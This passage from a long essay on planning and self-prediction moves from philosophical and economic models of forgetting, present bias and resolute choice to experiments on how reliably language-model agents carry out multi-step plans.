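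By his definition, something is up to a person if she can fail only by ceasing to try. Quitting is up to the smoker in this sense, however hard it is. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe the general problem as how to take evidence into account in a decision without turning the decision into an estimate. In one of their examples, a marathon assigns its places by lottery. A runner can only estimate her chance of getting a place, because her decision to run doesn't affect the draw.

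Marušić is right that something is wrong with answering "Will you be faithful?" with the divorce rate. But his view has an awkward consequence. Suppose 90 smokers each believe that they will quit, and each bets her doctor £10 at even odds. If one in nine succeeds, ten win, 80 lose, and the group loses £700 overall. Marušić could reply that a bet calls for a prediction. But many choices that depend on a resolution also call for one, such as whether to take a job that bans smoking.

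### Obstacles that a decision cannot remove

Even if Marušić is right about smoking, his view gives the cyclist much less reason to expect that she will stop at the bookshop. Suppose she remembers it on one evening in three, and on 10% of those evenings is too tired to stop. Her chance of stopping is then 30%. A firmer decision could make her stop whenever she remembers, which would raise her chance to one in three, but no higher, because on the other evenings she doesn't think of the bookshop and so never chooses whether to stop.

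It is unclear whether she "ceases to try" when she rides past. She is no longer doing anything about the book, but she hasn't given up on it. If ceasing to try means giving up, then stopping at the shop is not up to her, and her memory is more like the marathon's lottery. In that case, her decision may settle what she will do if she remembers, but she should judge from her record whether she will remember.

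Miscalculation similarly limits what a decision can achieve. A student who finishes her thesis later than she expected may have worked steadily the whole time. Her decision can affect how many hours she works, but not how many pages need rewriting. She never stopped trying, so by Marušić's definition finishing on time was not up to her.

A planner with limited foresight who has often noticed better options late, as the house seller noticed the dealer, can expect to revise her current plan too. But she can't predict what the revision will be, because if she could, she would make it now.

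It is still fully up to the cyclist whether to tie a ribbon to her handlebars as a reminder. But to see that she needs one, she has to look at her record as an outsider would. In his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*, Marušić accepts that people sometimes need this outside view when choosing precautions. That exception covers most cases for an agent whose main problem is forgetting.

### Limits on predicting oneself

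An agent that wanted a perfect forecast might try to simulate itself in full. Say it spends $D$ steps on ordinary deliberation and also simulates its whole decision process, including the simulation. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so the total number of steps $T$ must satisfy

$$T \ge D + T,$$

which is impossible if the agent deliberates at all. A rough model is affordable. If it takes a tenth as long as the real process, then $T = D + 0.1\,T$, and the agent spends only 11% longer than it would without the model. The cyclist's "I stop three times in ten" takes even less effort.

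Standard theories of rational choice mostly leave out the question of whether an agent's plan is a reason to expect the action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that does reasonably well in any environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of such an environment. Theories of this kind assume an agent that is outside its world and larger than it, and they tend not to model the agent's reasoning about itself.

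*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that even an outsider with full information sometimes can't predict what an agent will do if she is free to choose, even when nothing in her way of deciding is random. This could happen with a contrarian who hears each forecast and does the opposite. An observer can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret from her, but she can't do the same when predicting her own choice, because she would know her own forecast.

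Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a person cannot assign probabilities to her own options while she is choosing between them. Levi's phrase for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz examines two of their arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*

One of the arguments relies on the link between probabilities and bets. Suppose the cyclist has remembered the shop and is deciding whether to stop, which is worth £1 more to her than riding on. Someone offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she stops. She will buy it and stop whether it costs £6 or £9. The price she will pay doesn't show how likely she thinks she is to stop, because she controls the outcome. Spohn and Levi also argued that such a probability would be useless, because she need only compare the value of stopping with the value of riding on, without considering how likely she is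 to stop.

Liu and Price list Rabinowicz among the philosophers who think the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction is weakly supported or clearly false. Levi replied to him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) tries to rebut the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many theoretical uses for the probabilities that agents assign to their own options. Liu and Price defend the thesis on different grounds. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining normally looks at the sky rather than examining her own mind. Similarly, someone deciding whether to stop considers the reasons for stopping rather than looking for signs of what she will do.

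The thesis that agents can't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between matters less for plans than it may seem. If a cyclist decides in the morning to stop at a bookstore later, she has already made her choice, but she doesn't know whether she will remember to stop. Remembering isn't one of the options she chooses between, so a bet on it would reveal a probability, as long as the bet didn't remind her. The probability would also help her decide, for example, whether to order the book online.

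### Why experience may not correct the forecast

The cyclist knows her record, but many people still make poor forecasts about things they have done for years. One reason may be that they draw the wrong conclusions from what they did.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model a person who remembers his past actions but not his reasons for them, and who never questions a flattering view of his own motives. One of their examples is a student who goes to too many parties. In a simple version of the model, the number he goes to each month is

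$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + s) - \beta\kappa.$$

Here $\theta$ is how much fun he thinks parties usually are, $s$ is how much fun this month's parties look, $\kappa$ is their later cost, and $\beta$ is the weight he gives that cost. Suppose parties are really worth 12 on average and the cost is 10. He gives the cost a weight of 0.5 but believes the weight is 0.8.

At first he correctly thinks that parties are usually worth 12. He expects to go to $12 - 8 = 4$ a month, but on average he goes to $12 - 5 = 7$. Later he remembers going to seven parties but not how much fun they had looked. If he were as patient as he thinks, he would have gone to seven only if they had looked like 18, since $\tfrac12(12 + 18) - 8 = 7$. He therefore concludes that parties are more fun than he had thought, which makes him go more often. His estimate of what parties are usually worth eventually settles at 18. He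 then expects to go to $18 - 8 = 10$, and he does go to $\tfrac12(18 + 12) - 5 = 10$.

The student's forecasts are now right on average, and there is no longer a gap between what he plans and what he does. But he would have gone to only seven if he had known how impatient he was, and to two if he had the patience he wishes he had. Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication". He would pass the test economists often use for self-knowledge, which is whether people predict their own behaviour correctly.

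He also mispredicts how he will respond when circumstances change. If the later cost of parties rises from 10 to 12, he expects to cut back by $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ parties a month, but at first cuts back by only 1. He concludes that parties must be even more fun than he thought, and ends up going to 9.6 a month, 0.4 fewer than before. Heidhues and colleagues predict the same pattern in smokers who hear bad news about their health.

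Nobody had tested directly for apparent sophistication when the paper was written, but it cites a study in which payday-loan borrowers mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives. The false self-view isn't always harmful. If the student were deciding when to work rather than how many parties to go to, it could even lead him to behave as if he were patient. A similar mistake about memory seems possible. A cyclist who is sure her memory is good, and knows only that she rode past the shop, may conclude that she didn't really want the book.

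Gym members seem to make a different mistake, because they misremember how often they went. Sial and colleagues asked 1,242 members of a university gym how often they had gone in the past 100 days, and compared their answers with entry records. The members thought they had gone on 32% of days, but had gone on only 23%. They also overestimated their attendance over the next four weeks by 15 percentage points. Members who overestimated their past attendance by 10 points more than others overestimated their future attendance by about 3 points more.

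The members were also at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a day when they had gone than a day when they had not. Such a difference can sustain a false belief indefinitely. Suppose someone goes to the gym on 25 days out of 100 and remembers all of them, but remembers only half of the 75 days when she stayed away. She went on 25 of the 62.5 days she remembers, or 40%. If she thinks she forgets days at random, she will conclude that she goes 40% of the time. Another year at the gym won't correct her belief, because she will forget half of the new absences too.

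Sial and colleagues estimated that members with larger memory errors were just as present-biased as the others but less aware of it. The half who most overestimated their past attendance recognised about a quarter of their present bias, while the rest recognised about half. The less aware group would pay \$0.97 to make themselves visit once more, and the more aware group would pay \$2.53.

These are correlations, and an overly favourable view of oneself could distort both memories and forecasts. The experimenters showed some members a graph of their own attendance over the past 20 weeks. Sial and colleagues report that the graph alone had no effect on forecasts on average. Forecasts changed when the experimenters also asked members to estimate their attendance from the graph and told them that earlier participants had been too optimistic by about a day a week. But the effect was no larger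 for members with worse memories, so misremembering is probably only part of the explanation.

People can recognise present bias in others while failing to predict their own. Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, measured present bias in an online experiment with real work, on a scale where 1 means none and lower numbers mean more. Participants' behaviour gave an estimate of 0.82, but they predicted 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves. Present-biased people may also misremember their choices. Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026), in *Remembering past present biases*, found that they recalled fewer of their earlier choices than consistent people did, and Corvinus University reports that they remembered being more patient than they had been.

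### When correct distrust makes things worse

An agent may behave badly because it correctly predicts its later behaviour, so better forecasts would not solve every problem. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a 2026 essay, models such behaviour as a game between one person's selves on successive days. The selves all want the same total reward, discounted by a constant factor for each day of delay, so there is no present bias. Each self sees what the earlier ones did and has beliefs about what the later ones will do. The essay calls the agent "locally rational" if no self could expect a higher total by changing only its own choice.

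The essay's example is Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working and stays up late working every night. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't trust his later selves to work hard afterwards.

A simple example shows how this can be stable. Each night Dean can waste the evening (worth 0), work late (worth 1) or go to bed early (worth 2). Each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Dean works late if he has done so every night before. If he has ever done anything else, he wastes the evening.

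If Dean works late every night, he gets a total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If he goes to bed early tonight, he gets 2 and then nothing. He correctly predicts both outcomes, so he works late, although going to bed early every night would be worth 20.

The essay expresses doubt that the later selves would carry out the threat. With these numbers, they would not if each did the best it could. Suppose Dean has gone to bed early once and expects to waste all later evenings whatever he does. Tonight he still gets 2 if he goes to bed early and 0 if he wastes the evening, so he should go to bed early again.

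The same reasoning rules out every other bad pattern. Suppose every self does the best it can, whatever happened before, and let $m$ be the lowest total Dean could get from any night onwards. He gets at least $2 + 0.9m$ by going to bed early. So $m \ge 2 + 0.9m$, which means $m$ is at least 20, the most he could get.

The author is reluctant to rule out bad patterns in this way, because people sometimes carry out punishments that hurt themselves. If distrusting himself is part of Dean's identity, he might carry out the threat. The author conjectures that a shared identity can replace this calculation about later selves, but has not proved this. The author admits that the model covers beliefs about what later selves will do but not about what they will believe, and calls the agent in the formal example "obtusely dumb". The author ultimately aims to understand AI systems, and ideas drawn from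 human habits may not apply to them.

Forgetting can sustain the same kind of distrust without any threat. The woman who forgets by evening where she hid her key may keep using the drawer, although the safe would be better. In the morning she correctly expects to look in the drawer that evening, and in the evening she correctly believes she put the key there. Going to bed early once would show Dean's later selves that he had changed, but the woman can't remember in the evening what she did that morning. To switch to the safe, she would need to leave herself a note saying where the key is.

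## Choosing a plan when its later steps are in doubt

If an agent doubts that it will carry out the later steps of a plan, and it has no note or similar fix to rely on, it has to decide whether to start the plan at all.

The standard example in philosophy is Professor Procrastinate. Someone asks her to review a graduate student's paper before a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give the student mediocre comments, and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she accepts but doesn't write the review, the student will get no offer. She is able to write it, but if she accepts, she won't. Holly Smith devised the case in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) gave a well-known version.

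### Should she accept?

Possibilists think she should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists think she should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting.

One drawback of possibilism is that it requires Procrastinate to accept, and if she does, the worst outcome follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that this is so however high the stakes are. Even if the student's life depended on getting some offer, possibilists would have to say that Procrastinate should accept. They reply that she also has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write the review. The possibilist Fred Feldman agrees that a friend should advise her to decline, but he considers the advice false. Likewise, if hundreds of lives depend on a contrary child turning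 right, one should tell him to turn left. Feldman's reply is less helpful when Procrastinate is advising herself, because she can't easily follow advice she believes is false.

Actualism seems to let people off too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty by being unreliable. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to conclude that he should kill one today, even though he could refrain from killing anyone on either day.

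These objections are strongest when the later failure is the agent's fault. But Procrastinate might fail to write the review because she forgets, or because it takes longer than she expected. Declining would then be no more of an excuse than a surgeon declining to operate because her hands shake.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that Procrastinate ought to decline, but also that she ought to accept and write. She can't do both, but they argue that she could still do everything she ought to. Her duty to decline depends on the fact that she wouldn't write if she accepted, so if she did accept and write, she would have had no such duty. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, points out that this answer fails if she is only very likely not to write. Even if she did write, it was still unlikely when she accepted, so she still had a reason to decline.

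Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, avoids the conflict by arguing that an agent's options are only the decisions it can make now. He thinks options must meet three conditions. The agent must believe it can take the option, it must actually be able to, since the belief may be false, and agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He imagines a hiker, Jane, who is able to cross a raging creek but seriously doubts it. Crossing fails the second condition's counterpart in belief, and it would be strange to call her irrational for turning back when she doubts she can cross. Crossing also fails the third condition, because another hiker with the same beliefs and desires might be unable to get across. Deciding to cross is an option for Jane because it meets all three conditions.

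Procrastinate can decide now whether to accept or decline. She can't write the review now, and if she decided to write it later, she probably wouldn't, so declining is the better decision. Hedden thinks she may still be open to criticism, because she may be weak-willed or lack good evidence that she would fail. But if she has good evidence that misleads her through no fault of her own, she can miss the best outcome without being irrational.

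Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, also defends taking such predictions into account. Someone may decide to become a whistle-blower partly because she is confident that her resolve will hold, and nobody objects to that prediction. The trouble with Procrastinate is therefore that she expects to decide badly, not simply that she predicts her own decisions. Hieronymi thinks Procrastinate should look for a way to get the review written, and decline if she can't find one.

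There are limits to planning around one's own weakness. In an example by Stephen White, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. If he reveals a friend's secret to impress people, reasoning that he would have let it out eventually, he is exploiting his own fault. If he reveals it where it will do little harm, because he would otherwise blurt it out where it would do more, his reasoning may be acceptable. Hieronymi asks whether his next-best plan respects the reasons he would want to act on if he could count on himself. Procrastinate would pass this test if she declined for the student's sake, but not if she declined to get a free evening.

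### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose Procrastinate fails to write the review because she is present-biased. Writing it takes 8 units of effort on the day, and its later benefits are worth 14 to her, since she cares about the student. Accepting and writing is therefore worth 6, declining is worth 3, and accepting without writing is worth nothing. She gives half weight to everything that comes later.

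When the invitation arrives, all of this lies in the future, so halving the values doesn't change their order. But on the day she has to write, the effort is immediate, so writing is worth $-8 + \tfrac12 \times 14 = -1$, and she would rather not do it.

Strotz described two ways of dealing with such a conflict, and McClennen added a third:

- A naive planner expects to write the review, so she accepts. On the day she doesn't write it, and she ends with 0.
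- A sophisticated planner works backward. She sees that she wouldn't write the review, so accepting is worth 0 and declining is worth 3. She declines. (The economist Peter Hammond gave this method its name in 1976. Strotz had called it consistent planning.)
- A resolute planner accepts, and on the day she writes the review because that was her plan. She ends with 6.

Sophistication helps only if a better option is available. In an example from *Sophisticated present bias*, two present-biased people, one of them sophisticated, can each have \$100 next week or \$110 in two weeks. Both prefer the \$110 today but will prefer the \$100 next week. If they can change their minds then, both will take the \$100, though only the sophisticated one will have expected to.

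Resolute choice has the best result, but it is hard to see why Procrastinate would write the review once the day comes and not writing looks better. As *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to keep the resolve if doing so is best for the earlier and later selves together. Say Procrastinate could also book a writing retreat that guarantees she finishes, at a cost of 1 on the day. Both selves would be better off if she wrote the review without it. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, similarly argues that paying to bind oneself may be needlessly roundabout for agents who can be resolute.

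But once the day has come without a retreat, there is no longer a fee to save. Writing is still worth −1 and not writing is worth 0. McClennen's defender has to hold that the agent's resolve gives her a reason to write even after its advantage has been secured. If no retreat was ever available, the defence is weaker still, because on the day she would rather have declined than write. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez argues more generally that allowing for resolute choice brings the use of decision theory to assess choices into conflict with its use to guide them.

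Even so, people may be resolute. The experiment in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* recorded both what participants chose and how they valued the choices. Most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

### How much a sophisticated planner can lose

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, represent a task with many steps as a network of points joined by one-way links. Each link is a step with a cost, and the agent has to get from the start to the goal. The agent multiplies the cost of its next step by $b$, which is greater than 1, and counts later steps at their true cost. Procrastinate's half weight on the future corresponds to $b = 2$.

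A naive agent can do extremely badly. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort today and 50% more with each day's delay. With $b = 2$, doing it today feels like 2 units and doing it tomorrow looks like 1.5, so the agent puts it off. It makes the same comparison every day, and after ten days the job takes about 58 units.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent never pays more than $b$ times the lowest possible cost, however large the task. Their proof works back from the goal. Suppose the result holds at every point after the present one. The agent takes a step costing $c_s$ to a point from which it will pay $C_s$. The best route starts with a step costing $c_o$, to a point from which the agent would pay $C'_s$ and the lowest possible cost is $C_o$. Since the agent prefers its own step,

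$$c_s + C_s \;\le\; b\,c_s + C_s \;\le\; b\,c_o + C'_s \;\le\; b\,c_o + b\,C_o.$$

The left-hand side is what the agent pays, and the right-hand side is $b$ times the cost of the best route.

An agent that wants to keep its costs down is safer overestimating its own bias than underestimating it. If it thinks its bias is $b'$, and this is higher than the truth, its cost is at most $b'$ times the lowest possible cost. If it underestimates its bias even slightly, it can do as badly as a fully naive agent.

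Yet a sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one. Say a woman with $b = 2$ can clear her attic today at a cost of 10 and then take the rubbish to the dump, which costs 1 tomorrow or 1.9 the day after. Alternatively, she can have a firm do everything tomorrow for 21.8. If she is naive, she expects to go to the dump tomorrow, so doing the job herself seems to cost $2 \times 10 + 1 = 21$, and she starts work. The next day she puts off the dump, because $2 \times 1$ is more than 1.9, and her total cost is 11.9. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the delay, so doing the job herself seems to cost $20 + 1.9 = 21.9$, and she pays the firm 21.8 instead. This is 9.9 more than the naive woman's total, although the delay she avoids would have added only 0.9.

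A larger reward can also make a sophisticated agent refuse a job. For example, the first half of a job might cost 3, and the second half 3 if she does it the next day or 5 if she waits another day. Costs feel twice as large to her when she has to bear them immediately. With a reward of 9, she would never do the second half late, because it would feel like 10, so she isn't tempted to delay it. Starting looks like $2 \times 3 + 3 = 9$, and she starts. With a reward of 10, she would be willing to do the second half late. She foresees that she would delay, so starting looks like $6 + 5 = 11$, and she refuses the job. With a reward of 11, she is willing to start.

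The problem is worse when the agent is collecting rewards. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1 this year and its value is multiplied by 1.9 each year, reaching 13 in the fifth. In the fourth year, drinking it feels worth $2 \times 6.9 = 13.7$, more than the 13 she would get by waiting, so she would drink it then. Foreseeing that, she would drink it in the third year, and so on back to the present. She therefore drinks it now and gets 1, while a naive agent waits until the fourth year and gets 6.9.

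If a friend kept the bottle only during the fourth year, the sophisticated agent would wait for the 13. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that removing a small share of the links keeps the loss from growing exponentially with the size of the task. The guarantee is loose, though. If a task has 100 points and the agent removes a tenth of the links, the theorem limits the loss only to a factor of $100^{20}$, which is larger than any possible loss on a similar wine over 100 years.

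### Resolve in an agent that forgets or miscalculates

Resolute choice protects a plan only when the agent remembers it, as *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of the same book on the self, points out. If Procrastinate always writes the review when she remembers it, and remembers it with probability $m$, accepting is worth $6m$ to her, and she should accept only if $m$ is above one half. So even a perfectly resolute planner has to predict her own failures of memory, as a sophisticated planner would.

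The woman with the parcel could have forgotten where it was and still driven to the right depot, provided she remembered the instruction. A resolute agent might likewise keep to a plan after forgetting the reasons for it. This is risky because the agent can't then tell whether those reasons still apply.

Miscalculation is harder to handle. The house seller gained by breaking his plan because he had made it without counting the dealer. If he had been resolute, he would have kept to his mistake. He could instead resolve to keep to the plan unless he finds an error in it. That works for him, but Procrastinate may find "errors" in her plan as soon as she has to start writing. Hieronymi describes people giving in to temptation through reasoning they would not have accepted beforehand. This suggests a stricter rule, under which something counts as an error only if, on the day she accepted, she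 would have agreed that it was one. The seller easily meets this rule, since he would have changed his plan at once if someone had mentioned the dealer.

Resolve therefore suits an agent whose main weakness is temptation. It does not help with forgetting, and it makes things worse for an agent that plans badly.

### Improving a master plan piece by piece

So far the agent has had only a few plans to compare. John Pollock, a philosopher who designed an artificial agent called OSCAR, thought real planning was too open-ended for such comparisons. In Pollock's *Planning Agents*, a plan's value is the value of its goals, discounted by the probability of success, minus the expected cost of carrying it out. Like Bratman, Pollock thought an agent should leave details open until it needs them. One of his reasons was that a plan with fewer fixed details is less likely to conflict with later plans.

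In later work, Pollock argued that limited agents can't look for optimal plans. An agent can adopt both a plan to paint the house and a plan to buy groceries, and the combined plan may be better than either. Adding a third plan may improve it further, so no ordinary plan is the best one. Only a plan covering everything the agent will ever do could be optimal, and no limited agent can construct such plans, let alone compare them.

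Pollock's alternative, which he called locally global planning, is to keep a master plan containing everything the agent currently intends. The agent considers one change at a time and adopts it if it raises the expected value of the whole plan, without searching for the best possible plan. Suppose a woman thinks of adding a swim worth 4 to her Tuesday, but it would give her an even chance of missing a dental appointment, a loss of 10. The swim would lower the expected value of her master plan by 1, so she leaves it out. A swim on Wednesday would clash with nothing, so she adds that instead.

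This method can get stuck when two changes would improve the master plan together but each would make it worse alone. Suppose someone rents a parking space for a car she barely uses. If she sold the car and kept the space, she would be worse off by 3. If she gave up the space and kept the car, she would pay 5 in fines. Selling the car and giving up the space would gain her 6. Pollock could reply that she may treat the two as a single change. But a master plan with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so she also needs a way to guess which combinations are worth considering.

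### How doubt changes what a plan is worth

Suppose a plan has ten steps, the agent completes each with probability 0.95, and one failure ruins the whole plan. If the steps are independent, the agent finishes with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so a plan worth 100 when complete is worth about 60 at the start. A three-step plan worth 75 succeeds with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ and is worth about 64. The agent should choose the shorter plan, although it would get more from completing the longer one.

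A small error in estimating one's own reliability can change which plan looks better, and few people know their reliability to within a few percentage points. The two plans are equally good when the chance of completing each step is about 96%. Someone who believes she completes 99% of steps values the long plan at 90 and the short one at 73, so she chooses the long one.

The figure of 60 also assumes that the steps fail independently. Suppose instead that all the steps fall in the same week, and that the agent has a bad week one time in ten. It completes each step with probability 0.99 in a good week and 0.59 in a bad one, so the overall probability for each step is still 0.95. But the failures are now concentrated in the bad weeks, so more weeks have no failures, and the long plan is worth 81.

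The best choice also depends on how much value a partly completed plan yields. In the last two rows of the table, each completed step yields an equal share of the plan's value.

| | Ten steps, worth 100 | Three steps, worth 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, all or nothing | 60 | 64 |
| Failures bunched in bad weeks, all or nothing | 81 | 67 |
| Paid per step, stops at the first failure | 76 | 68 |
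| Paid per step, later steps unaffected | 95 | 71 |

The long plan is better in every row except the first. But an unfinished plan is sometimes worse than none, as when Procrastinate accepts and doesn't write. If failing takes away 20 in the first row, the long plan's value falls to 52 and the short plan's to 61.

Correlated failures make back-up plans less useful. If two plans each have a 60% chance of success and fail independently, at least one will work 84% of the time. If they always fail together, the second plan adds nothing. The cyclist's plan to order her book online if she misses the shop is a weak back-up, because on evenings when she forgets about the book while riding, she may not think of it at home either.

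Retrying a failed step can help more than choosing a shorter plan. If the agent notices each failure in time to try once more, and the second try is independent of the first, each step succeeds with probability $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$. The ten-step all-or-nothing plan is then worth almost 98, and the three-step one is worth 74.

All these calculations treat a missed step as a loss. But an agent may also drop a step because it has found something better, as the house seller did, and that possibility should raise the value it puts on starting. The agent therefore has to consider why it might not finish, as well as how likely that is.

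### Matching the remedy to the cause

Procrastinate might have any of several reasons for not writing the review, and each calls for a different remedy.

If she would forget, she needs a reminder, such as an alarm for the afternoon she has set aside or the paper left on her keyboard. For a longer plan, she can use a checklist. If the checklist raised the chance of completing each step from 95% to 99%, the ten-step plan would be worth 90 instead of 60.

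A penalty is a poor remedy for forgetting. Suppose she always wants to write the review when she remembers it, and she promises a colleague 2 units if she fails. The penalty doesn't make her any more willing to write it, and she loses 2 units whenever she forgets. Accepting is now worth $6m - 2(1-m)$, where $m$ is the probability that she remembers. This beats declining only if $m$ is above 62.5%, compared with 50% without the penalty. The penalty could still help if it prompted her to set an alarm.

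If she would run out of time, she needs to allow extra time. Her records are a better guide to how much than her sense of the task. The thesis students' predictions would have been about right on average if they had added 60%. They would probably have needed to add more than that to finish on time more often than not.

Where she puts the slack also matters. Suppose a project has ten tasks in a row, and the time each takes has a standard deviation of one day. She could add a spare day to each task, ten in all. But if the task times are independent, their total has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 days, so three or four spare days at the end protect the final date about as well as one spare day protects a single task. If the tasks all run late for the same reason, she needs all ten spare days to get the same protection.

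Slack doesn't help much against present bias, because someone who would rather start later can use up the extra week before she begins.

An agent with poor foresight should set a date to review its plan. If it can see only three months ahead, it shouldn't settle the details of a two-year project, but it also shouldn't reconsider the whole plan every morning. It can choose a date by which it expects to see further, and until then leave the plan alone and avoid steps that would be hard to undo. For example, someone moving to a new city might rent for six months and decide in the fifth whether to buy.

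A review date is risky for a present-biased agent if it falls when the unpleasant work is due. Procrastinate should review her promise a week before she has to write, when the effort is still in the future and she judges it as she did when she made the promise.

The remedy for present bias itself is binding, which means removing the tempting option or making it less attractive. Kleinberg and colleagues include deadlines, because a deadline removes the option of doing the task later. A penalty of 2, imposed immediately if she hasn't finished, makes Procrastinate write the review, just as it got the tax form done. She ends with 6, as the resolute planner does, and incurs the penalty only if something else goes wrong. Hieronymi thinks some unhappiness remains even when such a strategy works, because the person making the plan still can't count on the person who will carry it out.

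### When binding does harm

Binding keeps an agent from acting on bad reasons later, but it can also prevent the agent from acting on good ones. The house seller would have lost 2,000 dollars if he had signed a promise to accept whatever the last buyer offered. He might even have thought he needed the promise, because an outsider who saw him break his plans could easily mistake poor foresight for weak self-control.

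The harm depends on how much the agent is likely to learn and how hard the binding is to escape. Suppose that, with probability $q$, the student withdraws from the job market before Procrastinate has to write the review, which makes both the review and the other reader's comments worthless. If Procrastinate has bound herself so tightly that she must write the review anyway, she wastes 8 units of effort. Accepting is worth $6(1-q) - 8q$ and declining is worth $3(1-q)$, so she should accept only if $q$ is below about 27%.

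With the penalty, she can skip the useless review and take the penalty of 2. Accepting is then worth $6(1-q) - 2q$, and she should accept if $q$ is below 60%. If her colleague agrees to waive the penalty if the student withdraws, accepting is better whatever $q$ is. Procrastinate must not be able to argue about the condition on the day. "Unless the student withdraws" is safe, but "unless something important comes up" would give her an excuse almost every time.

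Before binding herself, Procrastinate should check that present bias is the problem. A rough test is how she judged her earlier changes of mind once the moment had passed. If she is present-biased, she will wish a week later that she had written the review, whereas the seller is still glad by then that he refused the 12,000 dollars. If she can't tell, she can choose a small penalty. Any penalty above 1 is enough to make her write, and a larger one only increases her loss when she has a good reason to stop.

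## Whether language-model agents carry out their plans

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act, for example by running commands on a computer and reading the results. It has limits like those described in the earlier sections. Its context window, the most text the model can consider at once, serves as its working memory, and its computation and number of steps are also limited. Such agents often write a plan before they start, and the software records everything they do afterwards, so researchers can compare the plan with the actions directly.

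### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The plan was a series of these words, given one per turn, and the model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

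All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of the seven in this test, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without error is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. These figures assume constant accuracy, but accuracy fell as the task went on.

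A model's accuracy could fall during a long task because the context grows or because the context contains the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a string of errors with more errors.

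The effect disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering. Qwen3 models with this "thinking" switched on did equally well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because the software deletes old reasoning, which makes each turn depend less on the last.

Thinking also helped models do more steps in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while its thinking counterpart R1 managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, with at least 80% accuracy. The models could see the whole plan in this part of the experiment, so the failures without thinking seem to come from too little computation rather than from forgetting.

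### Losing count and repeating errors

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports a similar decline on written arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy across models was about 43 percentage points lower on 95-step procedures than on 5-step ones.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) examined which part of a task fails first. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records in a row. For each one it wrote a running count and a simple sum, or flagged the record if it had appeared before. It became worse at recognising repeats late in the task, but made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the count in one of the model's answers to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the error remained about twenty steps later. When every later message began with the correct count, the model's count returned to the correct value within two steps in all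 20 runs.

Reminders can also harm performance. When Serval restated the rules before each step, the model began misidentifying repeats within 25 steps in every run. Inserting irrelevant text before each step instead made the count go wrong in every run.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, gave gpt-oss-120b a longer procedure. It had to compute MD5, a scrambling function like SHA-3, through 196 calls to simple tools, copying four numbers from each round to the next. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer got it right. Another 71 never produced one, so the success rate is 62% or 20% depending on whether they count. (Some were development runs that Pai and Xian aborted, so the fair figure lies somewhere in between.)

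The success rate fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages, where the model had not learned to use it, did not help. Those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

In seven long runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48. This is a very clear gap between plan and action, because the model had just done 40 rounds of the same kind, its goal had not changed, and nothing unexpected had happened.

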